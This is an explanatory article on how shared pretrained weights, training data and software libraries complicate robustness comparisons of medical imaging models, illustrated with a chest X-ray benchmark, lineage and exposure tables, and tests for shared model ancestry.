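# Comparing the robustness of machine learning models that share pretrained weights, training data or software

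## Robustness, shared parts, and three ways a comparison goes wrong

The robustness of a machine learning model is how well it keeps its performance when the data differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. In medicine, the shift might come from a new hospital, another make of scanner, or a group of patients who were rare in the training set. Researchers use the word "robustness" loosely. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) collected 274 records on the subject and uses the word for both resistance to small disturbances of the input and stability in new environments. A study that ranks models by their results at an unfamiliar hospital measures stability in new environments.

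Such rankings are harder to interpret than they look because many of the ranked models started from the same pretrained weights, were trained on the same images, or come from the same software library.

### Building a classifier from existing weights

A neural network computes its answers from a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Expert labels for medical images are scarce, so researchers seldom start with random weights. They take weights that someone has already trained on another, usually larger dataset (pretraining) and continue training them on the medical task (fine-tuning). The pretraining dataset is called the source dataset, and the medical one is the target dataset. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) described this approach as the de facto method in medical imaging, typically with ImageNet, a set of roughly a million everyday photographs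 in 1,000 classes, as the source. Newer "foundation models" are instead pretrained on very large unlabelled collections. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that they learn from exercises that need no human labels, such as reconstructing the hidden parts of an image.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the pretrained network. Linear probing trains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and freezes the rest. Both methods produce a checkpoint, which is a particular set of trained weights.

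Researchers then test the finished model in two ways. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new cases that resemble the training data, such as other patients from the same hospital. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses cases that differ from the training data in a known way. Accuracy can be much lower on the OOD test, even for everyday photographs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that classifies 98% of ID images correctly but only 82% of images from a different collection. Models with equal ID scores can also have different OOD scores. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares fine-tuned networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet with ones pretrained on a radiological dataset. Both did about equally well on ID tests, but in most cases the ImageNet networks'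 performance dropped more on OOD tests.

Medical studies usually measure a model's performance by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case (a patient with the disease) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Training also depends on chance. A random seed determines the starting values of any new weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe produces a different checkpoint when the seed changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fine-tuned ten classifiers of retinal photographs that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and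 the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the extra variation.

### What models share

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, tested ten published chest X-ray classifiers on 12 datasets from six countries. Their comparison includes all the kinds of sharing that matter here.

- **A software library.** Two of the ten, a DenseNet and a ResNet (both standard image networks), come from the library described in *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which supplies datasets, preprocessing and ready-made weights.
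- **Pretrained weights.** CheXagent, a model that answers questions about X-rays, is in the comparison twice: once as released, and once as a frozen image encoder with a new classifier on top.
- **A training dataset.** At least six of the ten models learned from MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection of about 377,000 chest X-rays.

Two models can share some of these without sharing all of them. The DenseNet and the ResNet share a library and a list of training datasets, but have different architectures and share no weights.

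### Six classifiers from two checkpoints

Shared parts can spoil a comparison through exposure, confounding or dependence, and an invented example illustrates all three. Suppose six groups each build a pneumonia classifier. Three start from a checkpoint pretrained on photographs, and three from a checkpoint pretrained on chest X-rays. All six fine-tune on images from hospital A and test on images from hospital B.

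| Classifier | Starting checkpoint | Image size | AUC at hospital A (ID) | AUC at hospital B (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photographs | 224 pixels | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Photographs | 224 pixels | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Photographs | 224 pixels | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 | Chest X-rays | 512 pixels | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 5 | Chest X-rays | 512 pixels | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 6 | Chest X-rays | 512 pixels | 0.91 | 0.88 |

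The average gap at hospital B is 0.05, and every pneumonia classifier pretrained on chest X-rays beats every one pretrained on photographs. These results suggest that pretraining on chest X-rays makes the classifiers more robust, but they don't establish it.

If the X-ray checkpoint's source dataset included images from hospital B, the test would be new to classifiers 1 to 3 but not to classifiers 4 to 6, and the figure of 0.87 would no longer measure performance on unfamiliar data. This is an example of *exposure*, which means any earlier contact between a model, or the pretrained weights it was built from, and the test images, patients, hospital or dataset. Even if the source dataset did not contain the test images themselves, other images from the same scanners and wards may make the test easier.

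Public benchmarks raise a similar concern. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the DenseNet had trained on images from five of the seven public test collections. Xu and colleagues measured specificity at 95% sensitivity, which is the share of negative examinations a model clears when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the positive ones. The DenseNet's specificity was 0.15 lower on five hospital cohorts that none of the models had trained on than on the public datasets. Exposure to the public collections may explain part of that drop, but the hospital cohorts also differed in patients, equipment and labelling, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

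Suppose next that the six groups move the test to hospital C, whose data was not used in any form to build the models, and the gap remains. Exposure can no longer explain the gap, but the two sets of classifiers still differ in more than their source data. The X-ray classifiers work on larger images, and a faint opacity may be easier to find at 512 pixels than at 224. This is *confounding*: the models differ in several ways at once, so the gap can't be attributed to any one difference, and an explanation can be wrong even when every score is correct.

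*nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of this in image segmentation, the task of outlining organs and tumours. A network called U-Mamba had appeared to improve on the standard U-Net because of its Mamba layers, a recent component for processing long sequences. But U-Mamba also had residual connections, shortcuts between layers that the standard U-Net lacked. Isensee and colleagues switched off only the Mamba layers and found that the scores barely changed, so the reported gain had come from the residual connections. On a set of abdominal scans, the network scored 83.69 without the Mamba layers, and one of the two U-Mamba variants scored 83.51, on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap with the reference outline. On kidney tumours, the scores were 85.98 without the layers and 86.22 with them.

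Finally, suppose the groups rebuild all six classifiers with the same image size, architecture and library, and the X-ray classifiers still take the top three places at hospital C. If the source dataset made no difference and the six results were independent, this would happen by chance once in 20 times, because there are 20 ways to pick three classifiers out of six. But if the quality of a checkpoint decides how all its descendants perform, the top three must be either all X-ray classifiers or all photograph classifiers, so the X-ray classifiers would come out on top by chance half the time. This problem is called *dependence*. The results of related models tend to move together, so six models can provide little more evidence than two.

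Real models fall between those extremes. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained several networks on CheXpert, a public chest X-ray dataset. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights disagreed on fewer cases, and had far more similar internal features, than a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. Shared data may also make models' errors correlated, even when the models share no weights. When Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model on the same housing data, the errors of every pair were positively correlated. Some of this correlation would probably appear between unrelated models too, since some cases are hard for any model, and the experiment included no models trained on different data for comparison.

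### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a procedure

Dependence limits what the six-classifier comparison is about, but the comparison still has some value. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) draws the necessary distinction between a checkpoint and the procedure used to produce it. The paper concerns BERT, a language model that researchers had mostly studied through a few released checkpoints. A result from one checkpoint holds for that checkpoint but may not hold for the procedure, the recipe of architecture, data and training settings that could have produced many different checkpoints.

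"Classifiers fine-tuned from this X-ray checkpoint do better at hospital C than classifiers fine-tuned from this photograph checkpoint" is a claim about two files. The groups can establish it with enough patients and a few fine-tuning runs from each file, and that is all a hospital needs to choose between the two.

The claim that pretraining on chest X-rays gives more robust classifiers than pretraining on photographs is about two procedures, but the groups include only one pretraining run of each. Another run with a different seed might narrow the gap or reverse it. Adding more patients or fine-tuning a hundred more classifiers will not resolve this uncertainty, because neither adds a pretraining run.

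In an artificial setting, pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed can reach similar losses (the training error that pretraining tries to reduce) but produce networks that generalize very differently after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks on geometric statements about cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each network to compute angles between cities within one of two regions, and tested it on combinations that crossed regions. The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the cross-region test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. They also fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each, and except in borderline cases the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Because this was a toy task with a six-layer network, and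 they did not test image models, the sevenfold range is not an estimate for radiology.

There is also evidence from full-sized language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times. They then measured how much each model relied on stereotypes about gender and occupation when working out whom a pronoun refers to. The results clustered by pretraining run. Someone with only the 20 models from a single run would have seen one cluster and might have taken it for the behaviour of BERT in general.

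Medical studies rarely measure how much results vary with the pretraining run. Raghu and colleagues described two ways to repeat a transfer experiment: fine-tune one set of pretrained weights several times, or redo the pretraining each time. They chose the first because it is standard practice. They reported an AUC of 96.7% ± 0.04 for a ResNet-50 on retinal images, where the ± 0.04 reflects variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.

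Even modest variation between seeds can make the gaps that papers report unreliable. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons of medical imaging methods whose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A gap of about one point was then very likely to support a false claim of superiority, whatever the size of the test set, because adding patients reduces the error from sampling patients but not the variation between seeds. Only gaps above three points were reasonably safe. The one-point standard deviation comes from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, so the simulation may be too pessimistic for large test sets.

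### What sharing is good for

None of this is a reason to stop sharing, because pretraining takes a lot of computation. Each of the 25 BERT checkpoints that Sellam and colleagues released took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Shared weights also help most where medical data are scarcest. In experiments by Raghu and colleagues, ImageNet weights raised the AUC of a ResNet-50 trained on 5,000 retinal images from 92.2% to 94.6%. With the full dataset, the gain was 0.3 points.

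If models share software that gives them the same image scaling, labels and division into training and test cases, those choices cannot explain a gap between their results. Isensee and colleagues ran most of the methods in their benchmark inside one framework, nnU-Net, for this reason. When they also ran one method, SwinUNETR, in a rival framework, it did worse than in nnU-Net on five of six datasets.

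Sharing can even make a comparison more precise. Suppose a group wants to know whether a new way of augmenting the training images helps. It can fine-tune one classifier with the augmentation and one without, both from the same checkpoint. The checkpoint's particular strengths and weaknesses then enter both scores and largely cancel in the difference. In symbols, for two scores *A* and *B*,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

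where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, which grows as the scores move together. If each score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two unrelated classifiers has a standard deviation of about 0.028. With a correlation of 0.9 between the paired scores, it falls to about 0.009. A single pair still describes only one checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the pair across many pretraining runs, so that the average difference becomes evidence about the augmentation rather than about the weights it happened to start from.

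## Recording what each model shares with the others

Shared weights can make a comparison more precise or spoil it, depending on which models share them and whether the weights were trained on the test data. Two tables are enough to record this. A lineage table has one row per model and lists what the developers built it from. An exposure table covers each pair of model and test set, and records any earlier use of the test set in developing the model.

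The chest X-ray benchmark by Xu and colleagues is good for practice because the weights of all ten models are public. Its 2026 version scores them on 466,135 radiographs, of which 80,576 come from seven public collections and 385,559 from five hospital cohorts in Japan, China and Germany.

### The lineage table

The "starting weights" column gives the checkpoint from which training began. "Training images" lists every dataset used to train the model, including those used to train its starting weights. Labels need their own column because two models can learn the same labelling mistakes from different images. The developer matters because research groups reuse their own code and sometimes their unpublished data.

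| Model | Starting weights | Training images | Source of labels | Library | Developer (first author) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Unknown | Seven public datasets, including MIMIC-CXR | Dataset labels, harmonised by the library | TorchXRayVision | Cohen |
| ResNet | Unknown | As for DenseNet | As for DenseNet | TorchXRayVision | Cohen |
| X-Raydar | Unknown | Six UK hospitals | Software that reads reports | Own release | Cid |
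| CheXzero | Possibly CLIP | MIMIC-CXR | Reports | Own release | Tiu |
| BioViL-T | Unknown | MIMIC-CXR | Reports | Own release | Bannur |
| MedKLIP | Unknown | MIMIC-CXR | Medical terms taken from reports | Own release | Wu |
| MAVL | Unknown | MIMIC-CXR, possibly six more datasets | Reports, plus disease descriptions from a language model | Own release, MedKLIP family | Phan |
| PsPG | An unnamed image-and-text model | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert | Unknown | Own release | Ye |
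| CheXagent | Unknown | Many public datasets | Questions and answers | Own release | Chen |
| CheXagent-AutoGluon | CheXagent's image encoder | CheXpert, plus all of CheXagent's | CheXpert's automatic labels | AutoGluon | Xu and colleagues |

"Unknown" marks what the benchmark's own description leaves open, and each model's original paper is the next place to look.

The models in these ten rows are far from independent. The DenseNet and the ResNet are related, and CheXzero, BioViL-T, MedKLIP and MAVL all learned to match radiographs with text using MIMIC-CXR. That collection is large, but all of its 227,835 imaging studies, from 65,379 patients, come from the emergency department of a single hospital in Boston (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-CXR*, 2019).

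MedKLIP and MAVL are even more closely related. Both replace the free text of reports with structured medical knowledge. MedKLIP links images to medical terms from the reports, and MAVL breaks each disease into visible aspects such as shape and location. In the 2025 version of the benchmark, MAVL (0.88) and MedKLIP (0.87) had the highest mean AUCs of the eight models on the 11 findings that every model could predict. These results are weaker evidence for structured knowledge than two independent successes would be, because the methods are related and both models learned from the same hospital's radiographs.

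The two CheXagent entries share an image encoder. In the AutoGluon version, the encoder turns each radiograph into 1,408 numbers, which classifiers then use. CheXagent itself answers "yes" or "no" instead of giving a score, so it has no threshold to adjust to reach 95% sensitivity, and Xu and colleagues left it out of the results at that sensitivity. The shared encoder therefore appears once in the specificity ranking, but would appear twice in any ranking that included both models.

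### Tracing the exact checkpoint

Names in a lineage table can be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues describe CheXzero as "built on CLIP", but CLIP can mean either a method for training a model to match images with text or a set of weights that OpenAI released. Two models that use only the method share no weights.

The DenseNet's training data are a more serious case. The 2025 version of the benchmark lists 11 training datasets for it, including VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection that is also one of the test sets. Those 11 match a list in the *TorchXRayVision* paper, but that list shows which datasets the library can load, not which ones were used to train a particular checkpoint. In the configuration file that TorchXRayVision publishes for its general-purpose DenseNet, the name of the weights file contains seven dataset codes: NIH, PadChest, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, Google, OpenI and Kaggle. A separate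 model page, TorchXRayVision's *densenet121-res224-all*, lists the same datasets except that it has RSNA, a pneumonia dataset, in place of Kaggle. Neither the file name nor the model page includes VinDr-CXR.

So if the benchmark used this checkpoint, as its description suggests, VinDr-CXR was not in the DenseNet's training data. Someone who copied the library's list into the lineage table would have wrongly excluded one of the few public test sets for measuring the model's performance on unfamiliar data.

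The same dataset can also go by several names. The dataset called OpenI in the file name is called IU-Xray in the benchmark, so a search of the file name for "IU-Xray" would have found nothing. "Google" appears to mean the images from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection that Google had radiologists relabel, and the benchmark tests on some of those images.

### The exposure table

A model can have had contact with a test set at four levels:

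- **Image:** it trained on the test images themselves.
- **Patient:** it trained on other images of the same people.
- **Hospital:** it trained on other patients from the same wards and scanners.
- **Dataset:** it trained on another part of the same published collection, with the same file processing and labelling rules.

Each dataset usually comes from one hospital, but VinDr-CXR combines images from two, and one hospital can contribute to several datasets. The next table compares the DenseNet with MedKLIP.

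| Test set | DenseNet: image | DenseNet: patient | DenseNet: hospital | DenseNet: dataset | MedKLIP: dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Unlikely | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIMIC-CXR | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChestX-ray14 (Google labels) | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| IU-Xray | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| PadChest | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes | No |
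| VinDr-CXR | No | No | No | No | No |
| MIDRC | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| Five hospital cohorts | No | No | No | No | No |

The entries in the image column come from arithmetic on dataset sizes. The published CheXpert dataset has 224,316 images, and *TorchXRayVision* lists 223,414 in the library's copy, a difference of 902. The official test set accounts for 668 of these, and the remaining 234 are about right for the validation set, which contains 200 imaging studies according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The library's copy therefore looks like the training portion alone, so the DenseNet was probably not trained on the CheXpert test images. It was, however, trained on many other images from Stanford, the source of all CheXpert images.

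The library's copy of MIMIC-CXR lacks only 15 of 377,110 images, so it must include nearly all of the 5,159 in the official test set. The library also holds almost all of PadChest and all of IU-Xray, neither of which has an official test set. It holds all 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14, and a second copy of 4,376 of them with Google's labels. The entries for these datasets are "possible" rather than "yes" because the library's developers held back part of their data during training, and the counts do not show which part.

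Reported image counts sometimes conflict. Xu and colleagues report training the CheXagent-AutoGluon classifiers on 225,008 radiographs from the CheXpert training set, which is more than the entire published dataset contains, including its test images. The discrepancy may have a harmless cause, such as duplicate files, but until someone explains it, that model's entry for CheXpert should be "unknown" at the image level.

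MAVL's row would have several unknowns. The 2025 version of the benchmark lists six collections, including CheXpert, PadChest and ChestX-ray14, as both training and evaluation datasets. MAVL's developers may have fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection to evaluate it there, in which case the released weights might have been trained on MIMIC-CXR alone.

Counting images can only narrow down the possibilities. Finding out whether a particular test image was in a training set requires a contamination audit, which compares the images themselves.

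### Why equal falls can mean different things

Between the public collections and the hospital cohorts, specificity at 95% sensitivity fell by 0.15 for the DenseNet, 0.13 for MAVL and 0.09 for MedKLIP. The DenseNet had trained on data from five of the seven public collections and MedKLIP on data from only one, so their public scores aren't directly comparable, and the size of the drop isn't enough to rank the two by robustness.

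It helps to split each model's fall into two parts:

fall = *D* + *E*,

where *D* is what the model loses because the hospital cohorts are harder, and *E* is what exposure had added to its score on the public collections. The DenseNet's fall is 0.06 larger than MedKLIP's, so

0.06 = (*D*<sub>DenseNet</sub> − *D*<sub>MedKLIP</sub>) + (*E*<sub>DenseNet</sub> − *E*<sub>MedKLIP</sub>).

If the hospital cohorts are equally hard for both models, exposure accounts for the whole 0.06, and the DenseNet is no less robust than MedKLIP. If exposure added nothing, the DenseNet is less robust to new hospitals. The two falls fit either explanation or a mixture of both.

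Part of *E* could come from a shared label vocabulary, even if no images were shared. For five of the public collections, including VinDr-CXR, Xu and colleagues took their test labels from TorchXRayVision, which translates each dataset's terms into a common vocabulary. The DenseNet and the ResNet were trained on labels translated by the same library. The labels for the hospital cohorts came from local radiologists and reports, so any advantage from a shared vocabulary would disappear there.

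*D* also has several possible causes. One is the mix of patients, which tends to change along with prevalence, the share of patients with a finding. Prevalence doesn't directly affect specificity, which is calculated only from patients without the finding, but the kind of patient can. In an intensive care unit, a patient without fluid around the lungs often has some other abnormality, which makes the image harder for a model to label correctly as free of fluid than an image of a healthy chest.

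Labels also differ between hospitals, sometimes greatly. At Jinling, a Chinese hospital, only 222 of 161,056 radiographs are labeled for edema (fluid in the lungs). In TAIX Ray, a cohort of intensive care patients from Aachen in Germany, more than half show at least mild pulmonary congestion, which the benchmark counts as edema. Some of the difference must come from how sick the patients are, and some probably comes from what each hospital records. Scanners and image processing also vary between sites and may contribute.

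The benchmark's results have changed with these choices. In the 2025 version, most of the models did better on the private hospital data than on the public collections. MedKLIP's mean AUC was 0.81 on the public data and 0.94 on the private data, and the DenseNet's was 0.82 and 0.84. The public averages covered 24 findings for MedKLIP and 17 for the DenseNet, while the private averages covered only four, all from Chinese hospitals. The gap between public and hospital data reversed in the later version, which used a different measure, different cohorts and different findings.

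### Recomputing the gap on unseen public data

Comparing results across public collections is a fairly easy way to separate exposure from the other explanations. The DenseNet, unlike MedKLIP, had trained on data from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, IU-Xray and PadChest. Neither model had trained on VinDr-CXR or MIDRC. Both had trained on MIMIC-CXR, so it can't be used for this comparison. If exposure helped the DenseNet, its lead over MedKLIP should be smaller on VinDr-CXR and MIDRC than on the four collections that only the DenseNet had trained on.

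Suppose the DenseNet's specificity is 0.48 on the four collections and 0.40 on the two, and MedKLIP's is 0.45 and 0.42. These numbers are invented. MedKLIP's drop of 0.03 can't come from dataset-level exposure, so it estimates how much harder the two collections are. Subtracting it from the DenseNet's drop gives

(0.48 − 0.40) − (0.45 − 0.42) = 0.05

as an estimate of what exposure was worth to the DenseNet. This assumes that, without exposure, both models would have lost the same amount, which may not be true. Repeating the calculation with other models in MedKLIP's place would show how much the answer depends on that choice.

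Xu and colleagues have published a file of 36,885 rows with the results of every model on every dataset and finding, so anyone can run this check without the images. The comparison should use the same findings on both sides and leave out rare ones. For example, only 18 of the 3,000 images in the VinDr-CXR test set show a collapsed lung. To catch at least 95% of those 18 cases, a model has to catch all of them, so the lowest-scoring case determines the threshold and therefore the specificity.

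X-Raydar would be an ideal control for this sort of check if it performed better than chance on the benchmark. According to AuntMinnie's *Can open-source AI algorithms help clinical deployment?*, its developers collected 2.5 million studies from six British hospitals, and none of the benchmark's test sets is British. But its specificity in the benchmark is only 0.05 to 0.07. Random scores would give 0.05, because a threshold that flags 95% of the positive images at random also flags 95% of the negative ones. Specificity this close to chance has almost no room to fall at a new hospital. Xu and colleagues took the model's poor results in the 2025 version as a sign that it transfers badly, but an error in preparing the images, or in matching its outputs to the benchmark's labels, could produce the same numbers.

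### Why TAIX Ray is a clean test, for now

The surest evidence that a model wasn't exposed to a dataset is that the dataset was released after the model was finished. TAIX Ray became public in February 2026, after the developers of all ten models had finished them, so none of the models can have learned from the public release. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (Truhn, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) describes its 215,381 radiographs of 47,724 intensive care patients, taken at University Hospital Aachen between 2010 and 2023. The Aachen group had used parts of the data in earlier research, but none of the ten models comes from that group. As far as anyone knows, the models weren't exposed to the other four hospital cohorts either, but outsiders can't download those cohorts to check the results.

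A good score on TAIX Ray therefore can't come from earlier training on its images, but a poor score is harder to interpret because the Aachen data differ from the public collections in almost every other way. Staff took all the images at the bedside with 18 mobile X-ray machines, and the patient's position and distance from the machine varied.

Radiologists at Aachen graded most findings from 0 to 4, and in the published coding 1 means "questionable" and 3 means "moderate". Xu and colleagues write that they treated grades 0 and 1 as absent and grades 2 and 4 as present, and dropped grade 3 as equivocal. If they used the published coding, they removed clear positive cases and kept mostly mild ones. For pulmonary congestion, 97,861 mild and 706 severe cases would remain. Mild disease is harder to detect, so this alone could lower every model's specificity at Aachen.

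Future models will also be exposed to TAIX Ray. Truhn and colleagues released it with a training set of 137,593 images, and a model that uses them will have hospital-level and dataset-level exposure to the test set. It should not have patient-level exposure, because the official split keeps each patient's images together. For recent models, the exposure table should use the date of the first upload as the cut-off, not the date of the paper (April 2026). The Hugging Face page for *TAIX-Ray* offered the images under a non-commercial licence while the paper was "not yet available".

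### When developers do not disclose the lineage

Some developers don't reveal where their weights came from. If the weights are available, a statistical test can often show whether two models share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from separate random weights.

Their approach uses the fact that the hidden units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the network's answers. So if two networks started from separate random weights, unit 7 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 7 in the other than to resemble unit 500. But if one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the two unit 7s will usually still be alike.

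To test whether two models are independent, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in a layer of one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that maximize overall similarity. They then use a rank correlation to measure how closely the pairing follows the original order of the units. This gives a p-value for each layer, which is the probability that independent models would agree at least that strongly. They combine these into a single p-value.

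They tried the method on 21 language models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test found all 69, with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format to hold. One of the related models was Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama also descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the first Llama model's did, even though the first Llama has separate starting weights.

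A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another version that tolerates shuffling and works across different architectures. It doesn't give exact p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed as p-values should be. It can also locate the shared parts. For example, it identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

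None of these tests detects shared training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same text, with different starting weights and the data in a different order, and compared them at four points during training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. This is how the tests should behave, because independence here refers only to the starting weights, so even a model trained to imitate another's outputs counts as independent if it started from separate weights.

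For the chest X-ray benchmark, a test of this kind should therefore find the DenseNet and the ResNet independent, although they learned from the same datasets with the same library. Someone would first have to validate the test on image networks, since Zhu and colleagues worked with language models. The result would settle the "starting weights" column of the lineage table but not the others. Shared data might still be detectable in the two models' errors.

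If the weights are also closed, no such test is possible, and the entry stays "unknown" unless the developer answers a direct question. An "unknown" should not count as a "no" in the analysis. A cautious analyst treats the model as exposed to every public dataset that predates it, and bases claims about its robustness on newer or private data.

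## Checking that the test data are new to every model

An exposure table depends on records, which usually cover fine-tuning much better than pretraining. A group knows which images it used for fine-tuning but may know very little about the millions used to pretrain the checkpoint it started from. If some of those came from hospital B, a test at hospital B is external to the fine-tuning but not to the pretraining.

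The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) compares model development to a closed physical system, where information appears only if someone puts it in. A developer who starts from a pretrained model puts in its entire pretraining dataset.

### Four properties behind "external validation"

Medical papers use "external validation" for tests that differ from one another in important ways. The table below lists four sets of images on which a group could test a classifier it fine-tuned at hospital A. The first two columns compare the test patients and hospitals with those used for fine-tuning.

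| Test images | Different patients | Different hospital | Unseen in pretraining | Unseen in later adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the same patients at hospital A | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New patients at hospital A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital B, with the same images in the source dataset | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hospital B, where the group also compared learning rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

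"Later adaptation" means any fine-tuning, further training or choice of settings after pretraining. In the last row, the group picked the learning rate that scored best on the test images, so the final score is probably a little too high even though nobody trained on those images.

A paper could call either test at hospital B "external validation", and readers could not tell from that phrase that the test was flawed. Even external validation in this loose sense is uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%).

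### Linear probing as a sign of leakage

The third column is the hardest to fill in, because developers often don't publish their pretraining data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead tried to detect exposure to the test data from the models' behaviour. They studied domain generalization, which means training a model on several domains (paintings, cartoons and sketches, say) so that it does well on a domain it never trained on, such as photographs. Studies of this problem usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, and the researchers suspected that these weights already contained information about the test domain.

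They compared linear probing, which trains only the last layer, with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning learns more from the training domains, while linear probing relies more on the pretrained features. They reasoned that if linear probing is more accurate on the test domain, the accuracy there comes mainly from pretraining rather than the training domains.

One of their datasets, OfficeHome, has 65 object classes in four styles: art, clipart, product images and real photographs. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four choices of unseen style. "Supervised" weights come from training on ImageNet's images and labels. MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised methods, which learn from the images without the labels.

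| Network | Starting weights | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Supervised | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Linear probing wins with all three sets of supervised weights and loses with both sets of self-supervised weights. Changing the architecture does not affect this pattern.

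The effect also depends on how much the test domain resembles ImageNet. PACS is a smaller dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Linear probing with supervised weights reached 97.7% when photographs were the unseen domain, and full fine-tuning reached 97.4%. When sketches were the unseen domain, linear probing reached only 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for full fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also froze the first one, two or three of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the rest. Accuracy rose as they froze more of the network on four test domains, including the real photographs of OfficeHome.

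Based on these and related experiments, they recommended comparing methods using self-supervised or random starting weights, and testing each trained model on several unseen domains. The second recommendation is needed because researchers can also leak test data by choosing the settings that score best on it. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a method called RSC. Its developers compared several versions by their accuracy on the PACS domains left out of training and kept the best one, which averaged 82.9%, against 79.9% for the baseline.

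Yu and colleagues found that choosing settings by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy gained 1.26 points on three domains of the NICO++ photograph dataset when each test domain could have its own settings. The gain fell to 0.72 points when all three domains had to share the same settings. In a medical study, several unseen hospitals would correspond to these domains.

Finally, they reranked ten domain generalization methods under the new rules. With MoCo-v2 weights, RSC rose from seventh place to second, Fishr fell from third to eighth, and SagNet fell from fourth to ninth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over training, stayed first.

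Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, since the methods in fifth to tenth place were within one point of each other. The new ranking also differed in the weights, the number of test domains on the larger datasets, and the search for settings. The comparison shows that a ranking of methods can depend on the weights they start from, but not that leakage caused the changes.

### A rival explanation: fine-tuning damages good features

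There is another reason why linear probing might win, and it needs no leakage. Kumar and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning distorts features that were already good. They proved this for a simple network with two linear layers. The first layer, *B*, turns an input *x* into features, and the second, *v*, turns the features into an answer. If the rows of *X* are the training inputs and *Y* holds the correct answers, the squared error is

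*L* = ‖*XB*ᵀ*v* − *Y*‖²,

and its gradient with respect to the feature layer is

∇<sub>*B*</sub>*L* = 2*v*(*XB*ᵀ*v* − *Y*)ᵀ*X*.

If a direction *u* is absent from the training data, then *Xu* = 0. The gradient multiplied by *u* is then also zero, so training never changes the features in that direction. Training does change the features in the directions the data cover, and the last layer adjusts to those changes. As a result, the last layer no longer fits the features of an OOD input that lies partly in the uncovered directions. Linear probing avoids this mismatch because it doesn't change *B*.

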